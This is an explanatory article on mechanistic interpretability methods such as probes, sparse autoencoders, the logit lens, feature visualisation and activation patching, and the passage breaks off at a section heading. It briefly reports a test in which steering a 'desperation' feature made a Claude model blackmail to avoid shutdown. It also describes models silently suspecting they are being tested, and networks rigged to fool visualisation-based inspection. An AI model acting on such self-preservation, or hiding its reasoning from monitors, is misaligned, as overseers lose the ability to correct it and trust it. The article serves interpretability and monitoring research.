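# Intervention-based mechanistic interpretability: locating a signal, intervening on it and using negative controls

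## What it takes to show how a network does something

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by describing the computation inside it. As the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it, developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs are right, and nobody records what those numbers are for. So researchers study a trained network roughly as biologists study an organism, by forming a hypothesis about how it does something and then looking for evidence.

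One such hypothesis concerns a language model that continues the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The hypothesis is that the model first works out "spider" and then uses it to get "8". The example comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study by the AI company Anthropic. The word "spider" appears in neither the text nor the answer, so the hypothesis is about a step that happens entirely inside the model.

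Other explanations are possible. The training text may have contained webs, legs and the number eight close together so often that the model goes straight from webs and legs to "8". Or the model may represent "spider" only as a by-product and reach "8" some other way. The model would give the same answer in every case, so we can't tell from the answer alone which explanation is right.

To separate these possibilities, researchers take four steps. They first read a signal, a quantity inside the network that is high when spiders are relevant and low when they aren't. They then locate it by finding the layers and word positions that carry it. Next, they predict what an intervention on the signal will do, and test the prediction. For example, replacing the signal for "spider" with the one for "ant" should change the answer to "6", as it did in the Anthropic study. Finally, they run controls,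 such as an equally large change unrelated to animals, because any large enough disturbance will alter the model's output.

### How a transformer computes

Almost all current language models are transformers. Much interpretability work uses the description of them in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. The stream is a few hundred numbers wide in small models and can be tens of thousands wide in large ones. The model then applies a series of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so the stream at any depth is the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier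 layers. The numbers the network computes for a given input are its activations.

A layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and their job is to move information between positions. If $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, a head adds the following to the stream at position $i$:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

The matrix $W_V$ determines what the head reads, $A_{ij}$ determines how much position $i$ takes from position $j$, and $W_O$ determines how the head writes the result. Training fixes the $W$ matrices, but the head recomputes $A$ for each input. In the spider question, the last token is "is", which on its own has nothing to do with webs or legs, so any information about webs at that position must have arrived through attention heads.

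The other part of the layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), is made of neurons and works on each position separately. In the simplest version, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, multiplies a fixed vector by the result, and adds the product to the stream.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and "8" is the most likely continuation if its logit is the highest.

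Each head and neuron adds a separate term to the residual stream, so a researcher can delete or replace one term and then run the rest of the network. Information stays in the stream until a later layer removes it, so the stream can carry a signal that no later layer uses.

### Features and circuits

A feature is a neuron, or a direction in activation space, that researchers take to represent one concept. A direction is a particular weighted combination of the numbers in an activation. A circuit is a set of features or components, and the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out some behaviour. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on networks that recognise images, did much to shape how researchers use both terms. The spider claim amounts to a small proposed circuit, in which features for web-spinning feed a "spider" feature, which combines with features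 for counting legs to raise the logit of "8".

Olah and colleagues found that neurons often don't correspond to single concepts. For example, one neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The standard explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied in small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. This causes some interference between features, which is tolerable as long as only a few are active at once.

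This pushed the field away from neurons and towards sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Two papers in 2026 renewed the case for neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed that MLP neurons give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to the output instead of what makes it fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

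Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream even if the neurons are free of it. The individual numbers in the stream also have no special status, since one could rotate the whole space, and adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. So a claim that the stream carries "spider" is a claim about a direction, whether or not there is superposition in the neurons.

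### Present, used, and the route

"The model represents spider" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the signal is present, meaning that some procedure can read it off the activations. The usual test is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict the concept from activations alone. Barez and colleagues describe many such findings from work between 2016 and 2019, on concepts such as syntactic categories and sentence length. But a successful probe shows only that the probe can read the information.

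A stronger claim is that the model uses the signal, so that changing it changes the output. The Anthropic study shows that a signal can be readable without being used for a given task. The researchers gave a Claude model passages in Spanish without naming the language, and they could read the concept "Spanish" inside the model whatever task they set. When they swapped it for "French" and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage after the same swap, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Writing Spanish requires information about the language, so the model must also hold that information in some other form. Evidence that a model uses a signal therefore applies only to that signal in the task tested.

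A failed intervention can also mislead, because the model may still use the signal. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) studies models that infer a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. A probe could identify the task with 100% accuracy, but intervening at any single position transferred the task 0% of the time. The model spreads the signal over the examples, and the intervention worked only when it changed nearly all the positions together.

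The strongest claim is that the signal is the route by which the behaviour normally arises. Even a successful intervention can fall short of this. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, explain why with a counterexample that Makelov and colleagues published in 2024, and toy numbers make it easy to follow. Suppose an activation contains two numbers:

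- The first is 1 for spiders and −1 for ants, but no later layer reads it.
- The second is 0 on every ordinary input, but later layers would respond if it ever changed.

A researcher searching for a direction that controls the answer may find the diagonal, (1, 1). If the researcher takes an ant input, (−1, 0), and replaces its component along the diagonal with that of a spider input, (1, 0), the result is (0, 1). Later layers respond to the second number's change from 0 to 1, and the answer changes from "6" to "8". The diagonal both distinguishes spiders from ants and controls the answer perfectly, but the edit works through a path that the model never uses on its own.

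Some papers treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) gives the example of researchers who show they can decode a variable and take this as a reason to believe they can control behaviour with it. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, argues more broadly that tracing a variable to a few components, carrying it from one run to another, or recovering it from a representation is consistent with the model using it but doesn't establish that it does. Eftekharizadeh tested this by examining whether a model's explanation of its answer reuses the computation behind the answer. In three models, every kind of evidence produced a favourable-looking statistic, but none held up under its own control. A fourth model passed on one measure.

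### Necessity and sufficiency

Interventions come in two broad types, because one can take something away or put something in. A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails when a researcher removes that component and leaves the rest alone. It is sufficient if supplying that component alone, in a run where the behaviour would otherwise fail, brings the behaviour back. Neither property implies the other, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) shows this with two tiny circuits in which C produces the output:

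- **C = A AND B.** Removing A or B switches C off, but supplying only one of them doesn't switch it on. Each is necessary and neither is sufficient.
- **C = A OR B.** Supplying either one switches C on, but removing one leaves the other to do the job. Each is sufficient and neither is necessary.

Experiments that only remove components, one at a time, will miss both inputs of an OR gate, and experiments that only restore them one at a time will miss both inputs of an AND gate. Automated searches can find one input and miss the other. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes a search that restores one component at a time and discards it as irrelevant if the output doesn't change. Restoring the first input of an AND gate has no effect, so the search discards that input but leaves it restored. Restoring the second input then changes the output, so the search keeps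 only the second input in the circuit. Which input it keeps depends on the order of the search.

Real networks have many backup paths, so the OR case matters in practice. If two groups of attention heads each carry "spider" to the final position, deleting one group may leave the answer at "8", and a researcher who stops there will wrongly conclude that the group plays no part. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that necessity and sufficiency are meaningful only relative to the interventions and contexts tested.

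### Where the approach comes from

Neuroscientists used both types of experiment in the nineteenth century. In 1861 Paul Broca examined the brain of a patient who had lost almost all speech and found damage in the left frontal lobe. In 1870 Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig applied electric current to the exposed cortex of dogs and made limbs on the opposite side of the body move. Lesions give evidence about what a region is necessary for, and stimulation gives evidence about what its activity is sufficient to produce. Both methods have weaknesses that carry over to neural networks. Damage can disrupt more than its target, and current can drive tissue in ways that ordinary brain activity never would. The big advantage of an artificial network is that a researcher can change exactly one thing, undo the change, and run the same input again.

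*Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, applied this experimental approach to the parts of a network. It noted that the field had no agreed way to judge its results, since some researchers wanted benchmarks and others wanted user studies. It proposed following the model of natural science instead, by making claims about small parts of a network that an experiment could prove wrong. Anyone who understands a circuit, for example, should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. For a family of curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1, the researchers set all the weights of a replacement by hand, following their account of how the detectors worked, and the replacement behaved much like the original. They acknowledged that such claims cover far less than the behaviour of a whole model.

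One of the essay's own circuits has since failed this sort of scrutiny. In this circuit, the example that introduced superposition, the signal from a clean car-detecting neuron spread across a set of dog neurons in the next layer. The essay's interpretation was that the network had stored "car" among the dog neurons for later neurons to read back out. One of the co-authors, Cammarata, withdrew that interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. Although the car signal was present in the dog neurons, Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination.

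### Single cases and averages

So far the evidence has mostly concerned particular mechanisms on particular inputs. Much of the field instead reports aggregate scores, each a single number averaged over many inputs or features, such as the share of 1,000 questions on which an edit changes the answer as predicted.

A single case traced from reading the signal through to the controls can show how a network got from a prompt to its answer, but not how often the network works that way. An average over many cases can show how often an explanation holds, or how well a method does overall, but it hides what happens on any one input. For example, an edit that works completely on half the questions can have the same average effect as one that half works on all of them, though the mechanisms behind them might have little in common.

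An average can also measure something narrower than its name suggests. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a comparison of sparse autoencoders for trained language models with those for models with randomised weights. The aggregate interpretability scores were similar in several settings, so they could not distinguish what a model had learned from structure that exists without training. Cammarata is similarly wary of the 2026 essay's headline estimate that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. The figure changes with the threshold for what counts as one job. Cammarata had tried leaving it out, but early reviewers felt unanchored without a rough number.

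## Reading a signal: example inputs, synthetic images and feature dictionaries

To read a signal, a researcher picks a unit (a neuron or a direction in activation space) and tries to describe what it represents, for example "this neuron detects curves" or "this direction is about the colour green". This description is a hypothesis based on what activates the unit, how the unit affects the model's output, or both.

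### What activates a unit and what it promotes

The simplest method is to run many texts or images through the network and look at the few that activate a unit most strongly. If they all involve spiders, the unit may represent spiders. But these examples cover only the top of the unit's activation range, and they are limited to what is in the dataset.

With image networks, researchers can instead construct an image that activates the unit as strongly as possible, a method they call feature visualisation. Starting from random noise, a program calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit, shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises its activation, and repeats. The aim is to find

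$$x^* = \arg\max_x a(x)$$

where $a(x)$ is the unit's activation on image $x$. Photographs of dogs often contain leads as well, so top examples may not reveal which of the two a unit responds to. Optimisation adds only what raises the activation, so it can help to separate them.

In a language model, researchers can also look at which words a unit pushes the model towards. The standard tool is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). The model itself applies its unembedding matrix $W_U$ only after the last layer. The logit lens applies it early, to the residual stream $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$:

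$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\, W_U$$

LayerNorm is the rescaling the model performs before its final step. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, as if the remaining layers added nothing. In GPT-2 these early scores often make sense. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the highest-scoring token was "oreceptor" in earlier layers and the correct "oregressive" in later ones. For a single neuron or feature, researchers multiply the direction it adds to the stream by $W_U$ and find the tokens with the highest scores.

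This works only if early layers use roughly the same directions as the last one. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found several models where the logit lens fails. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top-ranked token in more than half of the layers was often the input token rather than a plausible next one. Their tuned lens first transforms $h_\ell$ into $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$, with $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ trained at each layer to match the model's final output. It predicts that output much better. But the final output for the spider question is "8", so this training does not specifically favor "spider". The Anthropic study that found "spider" used a related method, the Jacobian lens, which estimates how later layers transform a direction. nostalgebraist had warned from the start that the logit lens shows only some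 of what is in the activations.

### Sparse autoencoders

All these methods need a unit to start from. If neurons respond to mixtures of concepts, researchers have to find better directions, and the usual way is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Given an activation $x$, the SAE computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Each entry of $f$ is the amount of one feature, and ReLU replaces negative amounts with zero. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature. So $\hat{x}$ is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its amount, plus a constant. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to minimise the following loss, averaged over a large sample of activations:

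$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the squared difference between the activation and its reconstruction. The second adds up the amounts of all the features, which favors leaving most of them at zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between an accurate reconstruction and a short list of features. Researchers fix the length of each column of $W_d$, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by halving every amount and doubling every column, without changing the reconstruction.

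Suppose an activation contains one feature, in the amount $a$. The loss is $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. So the penalty makes $f$ smaller than the true amount by $\lambda/2$, and the SAE leaves out any feature weaker than $\lambda/2$. A larger $\lambda$ gives explanations that are easier to read but omit more weak features.

The researcher also has to choose the number of features. Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on the early layers of the image network InceptionV1, using dictionaries two to eight times as large as the layer and three different values of $\lambda$ across five layers. Some previously uninterpretable neurons turned out to contribute to interpretable features.

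An SAE's loss has no term for concepts or for how the model uses them. An SAE can produce readable features from a network with random weights. SAE features come without labels, so researchers have to interpret them, as they do neurons, from the examples that activate them most and the words they promote.

### Curve detectors

The early model for doing this carefully is a study of ten neurons in InceptionV1, which Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) published as *Curve Detectors*. They claimed that each neuron responds to curves at a particular orientation, that it does so whatever the curve's colour or texture, that it has no unrelated second job, and that together the ten cover all orientations. They had several lines of evidence:

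- Feature visualisation produced curves every time, even when the researchers rewarded the program for making varied images. That linked the neurons to curves themselves, as opposed to something that tends to accompany curves in photographs.
- The researchers then sampled real images from the whole range of one neuron's activations. It fired in 11% of cases. The strongest activations came from curves that matched the visualisation, weaker ones from curves that were too flat or slightly off-angle, and the most negative from curves turned more than 45 degrees away. This added the neuron's ordinary behaviour, which a visualisation leaves out.
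- Many of the strongest images were of clocks, so the neuron might have been a clock detector. Its input is a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer, so the researchers could calculate which parts of an image had contributed. The contributions came from the curves.
- Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, which guarded against wishful labelling. The labels lined up well with the activations. Weighting each case by how strongly the neuron fired, images labelled as curves or imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. The researchers put the rest down to labelling errors and noisy images.
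- When they rotated images, each neuron's response peaked at its own orientation and faded as the next neuron's rose. This was the evidence that the neurons form a family.
- Finally, they drew artificial curves and varied one property at a time. Simple drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average, and colour made little difference. The drawings also revealed a weakness, since barely perceptible changes could move the activation by several standard deviations.

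The study is strong because its methods have different weaknesses. Clocks in photographs can confuse a reading, a problem the drawn curves avoid. A broad sample of photographs might reveal that the neurons have an unexpected second function, which drawn curves can't do. However, all of these methods examine only what makes the neurons fire. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) went on to reconstruct the algorithm from the network's weights.

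The original study took months instead of the week first estimated. Cammarata and colleagues thought most readings would need less work, because feature visualisation and dataset examples together are strong evidence of what a neuron does, and because they had understood the basics of curves at first glance. Later work gives reasons to doubt that a first glance is enough.

### Convincing patterns that mislead

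In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found the sentences from different datasets that most activated neuron 221 in the language model BERT. In a dataset of questions from the website Quora, these top examples were about the meaning of songs. The top examples from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from novels were about characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each dataset alone would have supported a confident but different interpretation of the neuron.

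To find out how common this was, annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had picked them. Some were a neuron's top examples, some were the top examples for a random direction in the same space, and others were random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, and both found a pattern in:

- 80% of the sets for neurons
- 82% of the sets for random directions
- 14% of the sets of random sentences

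The patterns were real in that random sentences rarely had them, but random directions looked just as meaningful as neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of this to the geometry of BERT's activations. Sentences on similar subjects lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often near each other and have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the sentences furthest along the same direction form a different cluster in each dataset.

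They did find some directions with a more stable meaning. Within a single dataset, for about a quarter of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. Under 2% of pairs had a consistent trend in all four datasets, which is still far more than chance would produce. They advised testing every interpretation on several datasets.

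Feature visualisation doesn't depend on a dataset, but it has a related problem. The optimised image may look nothing like the inputs the network normally handles, and a unit may respond to the two for different reasons. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a network that exploits this. Take a unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to doughnuts. Add a classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for a synthetic one. Then, with $k$ a large constant, connect them like this:

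$$A = \text{ReLU}(D - kE) + \text{ReLU}(F - k(1 - E))$$

When the input is a photograph, $E$ is 1, the large constant forces the doughnut term to zero, and $A$ behaves like the feather unit. During feature visualisation, $E$ is 0, the feather term vanishes, and the program draws a doughnut. The researchers could use versions of this circuit to make a unit's visualisation show anything they liked, including the Mona Lisa. Manipulating the whole last layer of InceptionV1 this way lowered its accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

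Nobody is likely to have rigged an ordinary network like this, so they also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. If a visualisation of "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the intermediate layers as photographs of cats do. They scaled the similarity scores so that 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 meant as similar as photographs of different classes. Visualisations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third.

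We can learn only so much from visualisations, because knowing where a function reaches its maximum and minimum, and the values there, places almost no limit on its values elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, this information isn't enough to guarantee a correct answer even to whether a new input's activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum. They recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses but not to confirm them.

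I don't think this overturns the curve detector finding. The rotated images, the hand labels and the drawn curves don't rely on optimised images, and the check on the unaltered network used visualisations of last-layer units, far from the early layer that contains the curve neurons. But it does mean that the finding depends more on those three kinds of evidence than the original study suggested.

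### Two features for green

An accurate account of what activates a unit may not show what the unit does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary notes, describes two features that were active when a Claude model answered the question "What is the color of grass?" Both features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, and were active on the same token in similar middle layers. Their top examples were similar, mostly code involving the colour green, and the words they promoted were almost all versions of "green". Suppressing Feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing Feature A had no effect.

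The researchers then looked at which later features each one feeds. They ranked these connections by the weights between features, adjusted for how often the features are active together. Feature A mostly feeds features for writing hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours on web pages. Feature B feeds features for naming colours in several languages, including one that makes the model say "green". This suggested that Feature A should matter when the model is asked for a hex code. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and suppressed Feature A, the answer changed from 00FF00, which is green, to 0000FF, which is blue.

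To see whether the approach generalises, they collected 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, suppressing only one of the features changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the candidates by how likely each was to be that one, using different information each time. The score is the normalised rank of the correct feature:

$$\frac{\text{rank} - 1}{\text{number of candidates} - 1}$$

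A perfect ranking scores 0, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.457 |
| Top examples and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Top examples and downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With top examples alone, Opus did little better than guessing. Giving it all the information helped modestly. In a group of four, the correct feature would move from an average position of about 2.4 to about 2.1. There were few groups, and they were deliberately hard because the features in each looked alike, so these results don't measure how often ordinary readings fail.

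The same problem came up with features related to "desperation". Anthropic tested them on Claude Haiku 4.5 in a scenario where an AI assistant could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Haiku normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Several features had similar top examples and promoted similar words, but only one had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Strengthening that feature led the model to blackmail, and strengthening the others had no effect. Someone monitoring the model for desperation could easily have picked the wrong feature.

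### Neurons or learned features

SAEs became popular because neurons seemed unreadable. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small language model for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. In his October 2026 essay, Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that neurons seemed unreadable largely because of poor tools and poor architectures. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were interpretable. After he changed the architecture to help deep layers learn, keeping the training data and model size the same, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were interpretable.

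Cammarata also has a different explanation for neurons that seem to detect unrelated things. He thinks most of them began by detecting one thing and then came to detect related things too. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the trained neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were an arbitrary mixture.

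*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, tests neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B more systematically. On each token, the researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the model they studied, and the model's loss (its prediction error) rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents describe each neuron. Given these descriptions, another model could distinguish passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy, and could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

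Tigges and colleagues also include random-direction baselines. These matter because random directions in BERT looked as meaningful as neurons, so a neat description of a neuron isn't evidence that neurons are special unless random directions yield worse descriptions.

Work at Anthropic supports using neurons as units of analysis, based on their effects on a model's output. One neuron that Shone and Dunlap examined in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on a prompt about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Those inputs have little in common, and an automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name "John", but in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the output. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. In a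 second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons for practical tasks. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Neurons are attractive mainly because they are parts of the model itself. An SAE is a second model with its own errors, and its features might reflect how researchers trained it more than how the original network works. Arora and colleagues have also shown that researchers can trace circuits from end to end through neurons, although many had assumed this required SAEs.

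Researchers still have good reasons to use learned features. Neurons exist only in the MLPs, while much of what they want to read, including "spider", is in the residual stream, whose individual numbers have no special status. Facts are also often spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts.

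Another concern is that a full explanation of one prediction would become longer as models grow, even if each neuron were perfectly readable. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that Goodfire's sparsity figures come from a single model, and measured how many neurons 23 open models need if their loss is allowed to rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has far more neurons, so it needed about twenty times as many on each token.

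The 2026 results make it hard to argue that neurons are unreadable by default, but they don't show which unit is best for a given question. A researcher could reasonably use neurons to trace what an MLP does and learned directions to follow a concept through the residual stream.

### Descriptions in plain language

With either kind of unit, someone still has to turn a list of active units into an interpretation. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) produce text directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to work together. The "verbalizer" receives an activation $h$ in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description $z$. The "reconstructor" receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises

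$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

where $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over activations and descriptions. The loss has the same form as the first term of an SAE's, with a paragraph of text in place of a list of features. After training, the NLAs accounted for 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

This loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. The researchers discouraged this by first training both on ordinary summaries and then penalising drift from that starting point. They tested for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

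A bigger problem is that NLA outputs often include false details about the text the model is reading, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one output included the name of a specific source that the passage didn't mention. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than details, or when they recurred over several neighbouring tokens. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could measure accuracy only for claims about the input, which can be checked against the text. Many of the most interesting claims are about what the model is planning or suspects, and these can't be checked that way.

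The researchers therefore treat a description as a lead and look for other evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user's first language as Russian well before it replied. One possible cue was the word "vodka", but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". They later found faulty training data with prompts translated into English and responses left in the original language.

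They also tested descriptions by intervening. When Opus was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description of its activations mentioned a planned rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit references with mouse ones, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. When the addition was strong enough, it redirected the rhyme about half of the time. This is evidence that the plan in the description had some influence on the poem, though some of the new lines were odd, such as one about a mouse in a cat's house.

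In other cases only indirect checks are possible. The descriptions sometimes indicated that Opus suspected it was being tested when its written reasoning didn't mention this. Nobody can observe the suspicion directly, so the researchers checked whether signs of it varied as expected. The signs were more common in evaluations than in real use, and became rarer when the researchers made the evaluations more realistic. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of real coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

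## Locating a signal by copying activations between runs

Once researchers can read a signal such as "spider", they need to find where in the network the answer depends on it. The main method is activation patching, in which they run the model on two inputs, copy an activation from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. Jesse Vig and colleagues brought the method to language models in 2020, in a study of gender bias. Atticus Geiger and colleagues used it in 2021 to test whether a network's internal steps match those of a simpler algorithm.

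### One patch, step by step

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate the method with two prompts. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris". The corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The experiment takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
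2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its stored clean value. The later layers then compute as usual from the altered state.

If the third run produces "Paris", the copied activation was enough to switch the answer. Most patches have only a partial effect, so researchers need a scale. The usual one starts from the logit difference (LD), here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", and divides the change the patch made by the largest change one would expect:

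$$R = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. Then $R = (1 + 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.6$, so the patch recovered 60% of the gap. A patch with no effect scores 0, and one that fully restores the clean logit difference scores 1.

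Researchers repeat this for every layer and token position and colour a grid by the results. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda does this in GPT-2 small, copying the whole residual stream at one layer and position at a time. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the corrupted prompt has "Mary" in place of the second "John". In the early layers, only patches at the position of the second "John" had an effect. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the final word, "to", and stayed there.

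The signal had to start at the second name, the only place the prompts differ, and end at the final position, where the model produces its answer. We learn from the map when the signal moves and that it doesn't stop at any word in between. The map doesn't show what the model moves, which Nanda points out could be the name "John" itself or the fact that this name has appeared twice.

Results from a single pair of prompts can also depend on quirks of that pair. For example, "John" is a more common word than "Mary", and this bias alone shifted the logit difference by about 1, out of a total of 3. Averaging over pairs with the names reversed cancels this bias.

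### Checking that a patch did what it should

A patch can get a high score just by destroying information. In the numerical example, a patch that destroyed all information about cities would leave "Paris" and "Rome" with equal logits. The logit difference would rise from −2 to 0, and $R$ would be 0.4, even though the patch did nothing to restore "Paris". *How to use and interpret activation patching* therefore recommends looking at the two logits separately. *Test, then Route* (2026) counts a patch as flipping the answer only if the two candidate answers together still have at least 30% of the probability.

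Programming errors can also look like results. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), patches to one model, StableLM-2 1.6B, scored about 1 at every layer, and 1.38 for a control category of questions. Equal scores at every layer don't locate a signal, and the paper treats them as evidence of an invalid patch because a patch to the earliest layer can't replace the computation in all the later ones. A score slightly above 1 is possible, however, because a patch may restore components that promote the right answer without restoring ones that suppress it.

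Patching results are also subject to sampling error. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports confidence intervals for patching experiments on Qwen3 models writing rhyming couplets. In one example, the first line ended in "bliss". When the researchers put in the activation for "joy", the model continued with "until they all became a toy". At the last word of the line, the peak effect was 0.48 in the 4-billion-parameter model (95% interval 0.25 to 0.72) and 0.74 in the 32-billion-parameter model (0.55 to 0.93). The five pairs of prompts used were enough to show an effect in both models, but the intervals overlap too much to say confidently that one effect is larger than the other.

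### What the pair of inputs leaves out

Patching finds only the parts of a network that deal with the difference between the two inputs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* shows how much depends on the choice of pair. Suppose the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in":

- Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates where the model handles the landmark.
- Patching from an Italian version of the same prompt locates where it handles the language.
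- Comparing "is in the city of" with "is in the country of" locates where it determines what kind of place to name.

None of these pairs would reveal the components that detect that the prompt is a statement about a location, since those do the same thing in both runs. This is partly intended, because a language model does many things at once on any input and a closely matched pair holds most of them constant. The two prompts should also have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one corresponds to a position in the other. Northeastern's *Week 5* course notes give "France" and "the United States of America" as a bad pair for this reason.

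Patching can therefore miss an important component. Earlier work on GPT-2 small had identified three attention heads that copy the correct name to the output on the John-and-Mary prompts. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second "John", patching missed most of these heads. Nearly every variant of the method found all three when they corrupted the first two names instead.

### Restoring and damaging

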